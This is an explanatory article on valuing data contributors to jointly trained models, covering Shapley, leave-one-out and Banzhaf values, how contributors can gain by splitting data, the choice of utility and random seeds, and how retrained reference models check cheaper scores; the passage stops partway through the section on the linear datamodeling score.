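# Valuing data contributors to a jointly trained model: scoring them, checking the scores against retrained models, and where the check misleads

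## What it means to value a data contributor

Data valuation tries to measure how much particular training data improved a model. The data can be single records, but they often come in blocks from separate parties, such as ten hospitals, a group of insurers, or the publishers of several thousand books. Each such party is a *contributor*, and its data count as one unit however many records it holds. The reasons for scoring contributors are mostly practical. Collecting data costs money, parties who get nothing for theirs may stop supplying it, and whoever runs the model wants to know whose data to buy more of. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes competing insurance companies that train a joint model of financial risk and must then agree on how to divide what the model earns.

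The usual rule for valuing a contributor comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked it out in the early 1950s for any group of people who earn something together. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied it to training data. Most of the difficulty starts with the rule's input, which is the performance of a great many different models.

### Pooled and federated training

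A hospital that wants software to outline brain tumours on MRI scans rarely has enough scans of its own to train it. In *Federated learning in medicine*, Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) grouped a public collection of such scans by the ten institutions that had supplied them, then trained models in several ways. They scored the models with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model's outline overlaps with a human annotator's. On one test set, models trained on a single institution's scans averaged 0.732. The best, from the institution with the most scans, scored 0.826, and the worst scored 0.614. A model trained on all ten institutions' scans scored 0.863.

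That last model came from *pooled training*, in which someone copies every record to one place, shuffles them together and trains as usual. This is often impractical for medical records. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, list the obstacles: one party bears the whole cost of storage and computing, lawyers have to negotiate many data-sharing agreements, and a single break-in exposes all the records.

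*Federated learning* leaves the records where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones rather than hospitals in mind. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to the contributors, or to a random sample of them.
2. Each contributor trains its copy for a while on its own data.
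3. Each contributor sends the changed model back. The data stay put.
4. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by the number of records behind it, and the result opens the next round.

Step 4 doesn't obviously work, because averaging the weights of two neural networks can easily produce a useless one. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network. The second result is the relevant one for a federation, where every contributor starts each round from the same model.

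Sheller and colleagues' federated model scored 0.858, against 0.863 for the pooled model, and needed on average 2.26 times as many passes over the data. The difference arises because a pooled run mixes records from all sites in every small batch, whereas a federated run fits each site separately and then averages the results. Ellrott and colleagues add that a type of case that appears only once or twice at each hospital never accumulates into a usable group.

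Training extra models for valuation is harder in a federation than in pooled training, where whoever runs the training holds all the data and can train again on any part of them. A federation's server holds none of the data, so the contributors must repeat the training rounds for every extra model.

### Utility, coalitions and seeds

The scores above are not enough to determine how much each of the ten institutions contributed to the tumour model, because an institution's credit depends on which others are already included. The largest institution alone reached 0.826, and adding the other nine raised the score by only 0.037. But the other nine might have reached 0.85 without it, in which case adding the largest institution would have raised their score by only 0.013.

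Valuing a contributor requires knowing how well models perform when trained on different subsets of the contributors, called *coalitions*. The *utility* of a coalition S, written v(S), is a number that measures how good its model is, such as the model's accuracy on a test set or its negative loss. Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of a data source depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. For example, a patient's record may matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network, and more for predicting whether someone develops heart disease than for predicting at what age.

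The empty coalition also has a utility, which is that of a model with no training data. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an untrained digit classifier starts at 10% accuracy because it is guessing among ten digits. With two equally common classes, the baseline is 50%. Many textbook definitions set the empty coalition's utility to zero, including the one in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The two conventions agree if utility is measured as the gain over the baseline.

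The utility v(S) also has some randomness that the notation doesn't show. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, and in a federation the server may also pick each round's participants at random. The *seed* is the full set of these random choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds end at somewhat different utilities, and this variation is called *training noise*. For now, we can treat each coalition as having one exact utility.

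### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a classifier that decides whether a scan shows a disease, and half of the test scans do. The accuracies are invented, in percent:

| Coalition | nobody | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 72 | 80 | 80 | 82 |

Contributors A and B supply nearly the same data. Either one alone raises the model's score from 50 to 70, but both together raise it only to 72. Contributor C is weaker alone, but it adds 10 points regardless of whose data is already included.

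The simplest score is the *leave-one-out value*, which is the utility of the full group minus the utility of the group without that contributor. This is what the group would lose if that one hospital left. For A it is 82 − 80 = 2, for B it is also 2, and for C it is 82 − 72 = 10. But it is a poor guide to what A and B contribute together. Their leave-one-out values add up to 4, while accuracy falls by 22 points, to 60, if both leave. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) raises the same problem for a data point that has an exact copy in the training set, because deleting either one leaves the other in place.

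The *Shapley value* handles this by imagining that the contributors join one at a time. Each gets credit for the rise in utility at the moment it joins, and one averages that credit over every possible joining order. With three hospitals there are six orders:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 20 | 10 |
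| B, C, A | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 11 | 11 | 10 |

The Shapley values of A, B and C are therefore 11, 11 and 10. C comes last, although its leave-one-out value is five times A's. Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision the hospitals face.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, for contributor i among a set N of n contributors:

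$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what i adds to a coalition S that doesn't include it. The fraction in front is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together, which gives 20/3 + 2/6 + 20/6 + 2/3 = 11 again.

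People like this formula because of four properties, and Shapley proved that no other rule has all of them:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the whole gain. Here 11 + 11 + 10 = 32, and the model went from 50 to 82.
- **Symmetry.** Two contributors who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same value, as A and B do.
- **Null player.** A contributor who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
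- **Linearity.** If the utility is a sum of parts, the values are sums too. Since a test loss is normally a sum over test cases, one can work out a hospital's value for each test patient and add these up.

Ghorbani and Zou list only symmetry, the null player property and linearity. They state that these three properties force the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiplier, and that leave-one-out violates them. The example of the three hospitals shows that both statements are wrong. Leave-one-out gives A and B the same value, and it gives zero to anyone who never adds anything. It is also linear, because it is a difference of two utilities. It therefore has all three properties, yet its values of 2, 2 and 10 are not a multiple of the Shapley values of 11, 11 and 10. It lacks efficiency, because its values add up to 14 and leave 18 of the 32 points unassigned. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) gives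 the uniqueness result correctly, with four axioms.

Whether the hospitals need the Shapley value's efficiency depends on how they use the scores. If they have money to divide, efficiency is close to indispensable. If they only want to find bad data, they just need to rank the contributors, and *Data Banzhaf* points out that values without efficiency can do that just as well.

Leave-one-out also fails a requirement separate from how a total is divided. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) requires that a contributor's reward rise strictly whenever the contributor adds more to some coalition and no less to any other. Suppose A cleans up its scans, so that A alone reaches 75 instead of 70, and nothing else in the table changes. A's Shapley value rises by 5/3, but its leave-one-out value stays at 2 because it counts only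 what A adds to all the other contributors together.

A contributor's Shapley value can fall when another contributor joins with similar data. With only A and C in the group, A adds 20 points whether it joins first or second, so its value is 20. When B joins with much the same scans, A's value drops to 11, although A's data have not changed. Sim and colleagues treat this as part of fairness, since a source whose data resemble everyone else's should earn less, but hospital A may disagree.

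Values can also be negative. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 British health centres as contributors to a model that predicts colon cancer, and Nottingham scored clearly below zero, meaning that, on average, adding its patients made the predictions worse. They suspected that the centre's patients were unusual, because older people got the disease more often in the data as a whole, while in Nottingham the ages of the sick and the healthy did not differ significantly. That guess is reasonable but not strong, because the training set had 3,180 patients, about 145 per centre, and a real age difference can easily go undetected in a group that size.

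### Why the exact answer needs so many models

Each of n contributors is either in a coalition or out of it, so there are 2^n coalitions, and the Shapley formula uses the utility of every one. The empty coalition needs no training, which leaves 2^n − 1 models to train. That is 7 models for three hospitals, and 15 for a four-centre federation like the one in *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury*, which is quite feasible. It is 1,023 for the ten tumour institutions and 4,194,303 for the 22 health centres. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 models, or 11 for the ten institutions.

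Lin and colleagues calculate the total computing time as the number of utilities times the time needed to compute each one, which can range from hours to months for a machine learning model. Averaging out training noise multiplies that total by the number of seeds.

The definition itself is also harder to apply in a federation. Wang and colleagues note that the Shapley value assumes that one can evaluate every coalition and that the order in which contributors take part doesn't affect the result. Without extra communication, the server can't evaluate a coalition that never trained together. Order matters because training schedules usually shrink the updates over time, so a hospital that takes part only in the late rounds changes the model less than one that took part early.

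This is why there are many shortcuts. For example, *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*, a 2022 paper, has the full group of medical institutions train the model once, in the normal way, and uses that run to score each institution by its Shapley value.

### Comparing two sets of scores

A shortcut produces numbers, and someone then has to find out whether they resemble the numbers that honest retraining would have given. The standard tool is a correlation. Take five contributors, D to H, with Shapley values from retrained models (the *retrained reference*) and scores from some cheap method:

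| Contributor | Retrained value | Rank | Cheap score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| E | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| H | 2 | 5 | 0.0 | 5 |

*Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs of numbers come to lying on a straight line. One subtracts each column's mean, multiplies the deviations pair by pair and adds up the products, then divides by the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squared deviations:

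$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2 \,\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The means are 6 and 0.3, the products of the deviations add up to 3.8, and the squared deviations add up to 40 and 0.5. So r = 3.8/√20, or about 0.85. The units cancel, so it doesn't matter that one column is in percentage points and the other isn't.

*Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When there are no ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a contributor's two ranks. Only E and F have swapped ranks, so Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. When contributors tie, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and the Pearson formula is used instead of the simplified one. For hospitals A, B and C, the Spearman correlation between the Shapley and leave-one-out values is −1 because the two rankings are exactly reversed.

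Spearman correlation is the usual choice in this field, but it compares only the order of the scores and ignores their sizes. If the five contributors split a payment in proportion to the low-compute scores, D gets 60%, but by the retrained values D should get a third.

Few people with 22 contributors will train four million models, one for each coalition, so in practice they compute a score that takes less compute and justify it by its correlation with reference values from retrained models, on a case small enough to retrain. Many papers correlate over a large number of coalitions rather than over the contributors themselves, which gives the *linear datamodeling score*. But the reference values also depend on the random seeds of the training runs. Hospital A's leave-one-out value of 2 is the difference between one run at 82 and another at 80. If runs on the same data have a standard deviation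 of 1 point, that difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

Noise in the retraining can also change the correlation. If it had put F just above E, the low-compute scores in the table would have had a Spearman correlation of 1.0. If it had put E above D instead, the correlation would have been 0.7.

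## Deciding what the score should measure

The retrained reference depends on several choices that extra training doesn't settle: which formula to use, what counts as one contributor, which utility to measure and on which test cases, and whether the value concerns one trained model or the way of training it. Two teams that choose differently can each compute their reference without error and still rank the hospitals in opposite orders, as the Shapley and leave-one-out values did for A, B and C.

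### Leave-one-out, Shapley or Banzhaf

Leave-one-out and Shapley belong to one family of formulas, the *semivalues*, which keep Shapley's properties except efficiency. A semivalue is a weighted average of what contributor i adds to the coalitions of the others, where the weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

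The weights add up to 1 over all coalitions. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the coalition of everybody else. Shapley gives every coalition size the same total weight. The *Banzhaf value*, which began as a measure of power in weighted voting, gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2^(n−1). There are far more middle-sized coalitions than very small or very large ones, so the middle sizes get most of the Banzhaf weight. For the 22 health centres, coalitions of 8 to 13 others carry 81% of the Banzhaf weight and 27% of the Shapley weight. A centre's result alone has a weight of 1/22 in its Shapley value and about one two-millionth in its Banzhaf value.

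For hospitals A, B and C, the Banzhaf values are 11, 11 and 10, the same as the Shapley values. The two formulas separate when somebody duplicates data. Suppose hospitals P and Q hold identical scans, and a model gains 20 points from either set or from both. P then registers again under other names, each time with the same scans. P's total over all its names is:

| | P once, Q once | P twice, Q once | P three times, Q once |
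| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 10 | 13.3 | 15 |
| Banzhaf | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result for games with diminishing returns, where a contributor never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. In these games, copying can raise a player's total Shapley value, but not its total Banzhaf or leave-one-out value.

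Leave-one-out passes that test, but unhelpfully, because P's value was already zero given that Q holds the same scans. Diehl and Wilson (2025), however, list a lack of replication robustness as the main shortcoming of leave-one-out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. The disagreement is mostly about what "replication robustness" means, since Han and colleagues only ask whether the copier's total rises.

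Neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf value protects P if Q steals a copy of P's scans. Before Q arrived, P's value was 20 under all three formulas. Afterward, P and Q each get 10 under Shapley and Banzhaf, so Q receives half the credit for no work. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the Banzhaf remedy in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. It's hard to see how any semivalue could avoid it, since symmetry requires equal values for contributors with equal data. Information about who collected the scans first has to come from outside the formula.

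Banzhaf values also don't add up to the total. With P registered twice, each of the three names gets 5, or 15 of the 20 points in all. Someone dividing money will be tempted to scale the values up to 20, which gives each name 6.7 and P 13.3, exactly as under Shapley. Rescaling therefore removes the protection against splitting when money is being divided, which is when it matters most. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, warn that rescaling can turn a loss from splitting into a gain, and they ask that raw and rescaled Banzhaf values be labeled separately.

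The Shapley value is the better choice for dividing money, while the Banzhaf value suits ranking, especially when training is noisy. *Data Banzhaf* proves that the Banzhaf value tolerates larger errors in the utilities than any other semivalue before it reverses the order of two clearly different contributors.

### What counts as one contributor

A hospital trust with two sites can register as one contributor or two. The usual approach, *group Shapley*, treats each registered group as one contributor, so the trust's total score depends on how it registers.

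In an example from Burnat and Davidson, two owners hold data that are worthless apart and worth 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one owner registers its data as two parts and the model needs all three parts, each part gets 1/3 and that owner gets 2/3. With n owners who are all indispensable, splitting into k parts multiplies an owner's total by nk/(n + k − 1), which is 1.82 for ten owners and two parts.

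Few contributors are indispensable, but an owner can also gain by splitting its data when contributors are ordinary substitutes. Suppose data come in interchangeable batches, and one, two, three and four batches raise accuracy by 16, 24, 28 and 30 points. Owners R and T hold two batches each, so each has a value of 15. If R registers its batches separately, group Shapley gives 8 to each of R's batches and 14 to T, so R gains a point at T's expense even though the data haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prove that, for data from a common source, splitting raises an owner's total value on average whenever the gain from adding more data shrinks by less each time. Here successive batches add 16, 8, 4 and 2 points, so the gain shrinks by 8, then 4, then 2.

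Their remedy, the *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, is the sum of the Shapley values of a group's individual records. In the example the four batches are interchangeable, so each is worth 7.5 and R gets 15 however it registers. The method is named for an extra requirement, *faithfulness*, which is that a group's value must not change when the other groups split or merge. The sum is the only formula that satisfies both this requirement and the group versions of Shapley's four properties.

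To see how much grouping matters in a generative model, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logo images from each of four brands. The utility was how probable the model made 20 images of a given brand for the prompt "A logo by" that brand. They then split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, did the same with Sprite's, and recalculated everyone's royalty share. Under group Shapley, the two brands' shares rose substantially and the others' fell. For the Vodafone prompt, Google and Sprite received larger shares than Vodafone. The faithful shares stayed stable.

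Groupings can mislead even when no one is trying to gain from them. In a second test, the same team valued the records of 442 diabetes patients for a model that predicts how the disease progresses. They grouped the patients in seven ways, by sex, age, body mass index and combinations of these, and added up the values for each age band. With group Shapley, the young, the middle-aged and the old each ranked first under at least one grouping, while with the faithful value the young ranked first under all seven.

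There are still reasons to prefer group Shapley. A hospital normally joins or leaves with all its data, so a coalition that contains a tenth of its records doesn't correspond to any deal the hospitals could make. Calculating exact group Shapley values for ten institutions requires 1,023 models, whereas Lee and colleagues allowed their approximation 20,000 utility evaluations in a test with at most 256 single players. In a federation, their method would also require hospitals to train repeatedly on arbitrary subsets of their own records. Very small sets of records may not train a usable model, so the method pads them with uninformative records, such as real inputs with shuffled labels.

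The faithful value doesn't solve copying either, as its inventors acknowledge. Burnat and Davidson instead cluster records that look like copies of each other, treat each cluster as one player, and train on a standard version of it. This fails when an owner cleanly splits a dataset in two, because the halves needn't resemble each other. Then only outside evidence, such as linked accounts or licences, can show that both halves belong to one owner.

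### The utility and the validation set

Changing the scale of the utility can reorder the contributors, even if the models keep the same ranking. In the earlier example of hospitals A, B and C, suppose we replace accuracy with minus the natural logarithm of the error rate, so that halving the error rate always adds the same amount. This utility ranks all eight models exactly as accuracy does, but the Shapley values become 0.33, 0.33 and 0.36, and C moves from last place to first. The new scale gives more weight to improvements made when few errors are left, and C is the hospital that still helps when the other two are already included.

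Diehl and Wilson argue that such choices often have no right answer, and they measured how much the choices matter. In one test, they looked at coalitions too small to train on sensibly, which can reasonably be given the utility of an untrained model, and varied the cut-off for "too small" from zero to a tenth of the data. In a credit dataset, the median record's Shapley payout differed by about five times the average payout between the least and the most favourable cut-off. Contributors with hundreds of records each should be less affected than single records, but the problem returns for language models, because one publisher's books alone are too little data to train a useful one. The cut-off doesn't affect leave-one-out, which uses only the full group and the groups with one member missing. A change of scale can't alter its ranking either.

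Different measures of the same classifier can disagree much more. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued the records of eight public datasets twice, once with accuracy and once with the F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found. They compared the two rankings by *Kendall correlation*, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

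| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

A correlation of −0.47 means that the two utilities put nearly three quarters of the pairs in opposite orders. The problems were small, with 100 training records and 50 test records, so one test case moved the accuracy by two points. Larger test sets might well agree better. Banzhaf was steadier on seven of the eight datasets. On Titanic, this is because the building blocks of the two measures agree best for middle-sized coalitions, which receive most of the Banzhaf weight. The Pol dataset shows that this doesn't always hold.

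A team that has already trained its coalition models needs little extra computation to check whether the ranking depends on the measure, since it only has to score the same models again. Tamine and colleagues shorten the check further. Most common measures of a two-class classifier depend on two numbers, the share of cases it correctly flags and the share it flags at all. Their method computes each record's value for these two numbers, then uses a weighted sum of the two values to approximate the record's value under any of the measures. If the ranking stays much the same across a wide range of weights, the choice of measure hardly matters.

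The scores depend on the validation cases as well as the measure. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, kept the training data fixed and added random noise to the inputs of the validation set. The Shapley values of the training records moved towards zero, their spread narrowed, and fewer were positive. The model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by a vote of the most similar training records and has a fast exact formula for Shapley values. Noise changes which training records are most similar to a validation case. Near the boundary between two classes, this makes positive and negative contributions cancel. Well inside one class, it mainly reduces the number of records with a positive value.

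Part of this shift occurs because Shapley values add up to the total gain, so their average has to fall if the model does worse on noisy cases. The result covers only nearest-neighbour classifiers. A uniform shrinkage wouldn't change any ranking, though it would change who clears a fixed threshold for payment. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that treats boundary cases and other cases separately and stretches the noisy values back to their original spread. But the correction takes that spread from values computed on the clean validation set, and someone who has those values doesn't need to correct the noisy ones.

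Some federations want more from a model than accuracy. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored 4 or 20 contributors on three further properties of the joint model. Fairness meant that the model gives a certain prediction equally often inside and outside a sensitive group. Reliability meant that random noise in the input doesn't change the prediction, and resilience meant that a deliberate attack on the input doesn't change it. With 20 contributors, the Spearman correlations between the accuracy scores and the other scores lay between −0.08 and 0.08. With 4, they ranged from −0.39 to 0.31. Pejo concludes that accuracy alone is an inadequate basis for rewards.

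The conclusion is plausible, but correlations near zero are weak evidence for it. In half of the settings every contributor held a random sample of the same data, so their true values differed little, and noise alone would produce a correlation near zero. The properties are also strange utilities, because a useless model that gives everybody the same answer is perfectly fair and perfectly reliable by these definitions. In the image experiments, reliability and resilience were around 0.9 after the first round of training and fell to between 0.05 and 0.3 as the model learned, so a contributor who teaches the model nothing can look valuable. A federation that cares about these properties would do better to combine them with accuracy in one utility, at agreed weights. Semivalues are linear, so it can compute the value for each property once and change the weights later without retraining.

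### One trained model or the training procedure

Because training involves randomness, a score can measure either what a contributor's data did for one particular model or what it does on average across possible training runs. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Kujawa and colleagues, 2023) considers a released model that many people use. To measure a contributor's effect on that model, one replays the run for each coalition in the same random order, skipping the records of absent contributors. Alternatively, one averages each coalition's utility over all the random orders that training might have taken. The resulting value describes the models that the procedure tends to produce.

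Suppose the released model scores 82, and a replay of its run without hospital A's scans scores 78. Averaged over many seeds, models trained with A's scans score 82 and models trained without them score 80. Then A's leave-one-out value is 4 for the released model and 2 for the training procedure, and both numbers are correct. A score that estimates the 4 will disagree with a reference retrained on fresh seeds, which estimates the 2. This applies to In-Run Data Shapley, which computes scores during the training run and is meant to value data for the released model. A low correlation with retrained models doesn't show whether such a score is right or wrong. Testing it requires a reference for the same run. Replays are an imperfect reference, because skipping a hospital's records changes the early steps, which can lead to a quite different neural network, much as a new seed can.

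If the group sells one model and divides the revenue, there is a case for basing the scores on that model. But two hospitals with equally good data can then earn different amounts by luck, because of the order in which training reached their records. Averaging over seeds removes this luck and is the better guide for deciding whom to invite next time, but it requires several training runs for every coalition.

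Sampling data creates a similar ambiguity. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, describe hospitals that supply a random batch of 500 patient records per request instead of their full databases. Each new batch gives new Shapley values. In a made-up example with three providers, one draw gives 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5, another gives 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5, and the averages are 2.25, 2.75 and 3.5. Each set ranks the providers differently. A buyer who pays for one delivered batch needs the value of that batch, while someone who licenses access for years needs the average and variance, both of which Jia and Pei estimate.

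### What the size of a dataset is worth

It is tempting to skip all this and pay by the number of records. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, show when that would be roughly right. They keep one contributor's data fixed and let the number of other contributors, drawn at random from a common population, grow. For large n, the contributor's Shapley value approaches

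$$\Theta_i = \frac{m_i}{\bar m} \cdot c_i \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

where m_i is the number of records that contributor i holds and m̄ is the average number. The signal c_i measures how far the contributor's mix of data differs from the typical mix, counting only differences that affect the utility. It is positive if a shift of the whole pool towards this contributor's data would improve the model.

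When a dataset joins a large coalition, the pool's mix moves slightly towards that dataset, in proportion to its share of the records. For a coalition of k typical contributors, that share is about m_i/(k m̄), so the utility changes by about that share times c_i. The Shapley value averages this change over all coalition sizes, which produces the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...

The number of records multiplies the signal, so between two contributors with the same mix of data, the one with twice the records has about twice the value. If a contributor's data match the typical mix, c_i is zero and the formula gives zero however many records there are. A large dataset that pulls the pool in a harmful direction has a large negative value. Paying per record is therefore defensible only among contributors whose data are alike.

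The formula also describes how values shrink as the number of contributors grows. For a contributor of average size, the factor after c_i falls from 0.28 with 10 contributors to 0.0075 with 1,000, a 38-fold drop for a 100-fold increase in contributors. With 1,000 contributors, an approximation error of 0.01 can exceed the value itself.

Ten hospitals shouldn't use the formula to set prices for their data. Its relative error shrinks only like 1/log n, where n is the number of contributors. The term it leaves out is of the order of an equal share of the total gain, which in a small group can easily outweigh the part it does compute. The analysis also assumes that utility depends only on the mix of the data, not the amount, so duplicating every record changes nothing, and collecting ten times as many typical scans helps only by making the mix more representative. Tamine and colleagues tested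 the formula on synthetic data with up to 3,500 contributors, and they note that it doesn't cover utilities that come out of complex training procedures.

### What a valuation must declare

A table of contributor scores is hard to interpret, and impossible to check, unless whoever publishes it also declares:

- the formula, and whether anyone rescaled the values to a fixed total;
- what counts as one contributor, and how the valuation treats split or copied data;
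- the utility, including its scale, its baseline and the rule for coalitions too small to train on;
- where the validation cases come from, how many there are and who chose them;
- whether the value belongs to one released model or to an average over seeds, and to one delivered batch or to the source behind it.

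## Building a retrained reference and measuring agreement with it

Once the hospitals have settled what the score should measure, they can train the models that will serve as the yardstick for cheap scores. The steps are the same for every design:

1. Fix one training recipe for all coalitions.
2. Choose the coalitions to train before computing any contributor scores.
3. Choose the seeds, and use the same ones for every coalition.
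4. Train a new model for each coalition and seed, and record its utility.
5. Calculate the reference from the recorded utilities.

Step 1 requires choosing whether to fix the number of passes each model makes over its data or the number of training steps it takes. If every model makes three passes, a coalition with half the records takes half as many steps, so its model may be worse partly because it trained less. If every model takes the same number of steps, small coalitions go over each record more often. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attribution method for language models, fixed the number of passes. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) fixed the number of steps when training transformers. The better choice is whichever the contributors would actually use if one of them left.

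Step 2 guards against a biased test. If a team computes the scores first and then retrains only for the contributors that look important, it learns little about the rest of the ranking.

### Which coalitions to train

With up to about ten contributors, a team can often train every coalition. Heidari and colleagues did this with eight groups of data, each holding eleven facts that linked eleven entities through a relation. Two groups taught relation A, one taught B, one taught C, and four taught relations that the main test never used. The model was a set of small probability tables, and its utility was the average log probability of the right answer when it had to chain A, B and C. Measuring all 256 coalitions with each of three seeds took 765 training runs, because the empty coalition kept its initial tables. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, on news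 articles, using 4,608 runs to cover 256 coalitions, six model settings and three seeds.

A complete set of utilities from one seed gives exact Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values for that seed, but Heidari and colleagues note that these values don't represent an average over training randomness. One can get that average by calculating the Shapley values for each seed and taking their mean. Because the Shapley value is linear, this gives the same result as averaging the utilities first, and the separate values also show how much the reference varies from seed to seed.

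With more contributors, a team has to sample coalitions, usually at random and all of one size. Li and colleagues drew 100 random halves of a corpus of 232,585 text sequences and trained five copies of GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on each half, for a total of 500 models. Five seeds per subset is a common choice, according to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026), but the paper's correction for training noise can reproduce the same result with between a fifth and half of the runs.

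To measure only what happens when one contributor leaves, it's enough to train the full model and one model per removal. The two utilities are usually close, so noise can exceed the difference between them. Li and colleagues reduced the noise with *paired seeds*. Within each seed, the full run and the removal runs started from the same weights and went through the data in the same order, in the same batches of eight. To remove a sequence, they took it out of its batch and left the other seven in place, so that no later batch shifted. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

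The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the paired runs are correlated. When single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the earlier example of hospital A, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, that falls to about 0.45, and it would take ten times as many unpaired runs to reach the same precision.

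Li and colleagues paired their runs and still used 50 seeds. They picked 50 of 1,024 text sequences at random for removal and trained 51 models per seed, 2,550 in all. For each of 487 test texts, they correlated the attribution scores of the 50 sequences with the average rise in loss after each removal. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an older method of the same kind.

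Pairing should help less when the data removed is a whole hospital's. Removing one sequence out of 1,024 changes one batch in 128 on each pass. A hospital with a tenth of the records has at least one record in 57% of batches of eight, so removing it changes most batches and the paired models diverge sooner. In a federation, the server would also have to use the same random schedule of participants for both models in a pair.

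The table compares the cost of these designs, with five seeds in the last column:

| Design | Training runs | Published example | Ten hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every coalition | (2^n − 1) × seeds | 765 | 5,115 |
| Random coalitions of one size | coalitions × seeds | 500 | 1,260 for all 252 coalitions of five |
| Single removals, paired seeds | (removals + 1) × seeds | 2,550 | 55 |

### Correlating scores with reference Shapley values

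The most direct check is the Spearman correlation between the low-compute scores and the reference Shapley values, with one point per contributor, as in the example of contributors D to H. A high correlation means that the low-compute method ranks the contributors much as full retraining would. This is the relevant check for a group that has agreed to pay by Shapley value.

Checking scores against Shapley values from retrained models requires the utility of every coalition, or at least a good estimate of the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. The check also compares very few points. Three hospitals can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking without ties has a one in six chance of being exactly right.

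### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the scores on coalitions instead of contributors. Take coalitions S₁ to S_M, all of the same size, and let τ_i be the score of contributor i. Then

$$\text{LDS} = \text{Spearman}_{j=1,\dots,M}\Bigl(v(S_j),\ \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Bigr)$$

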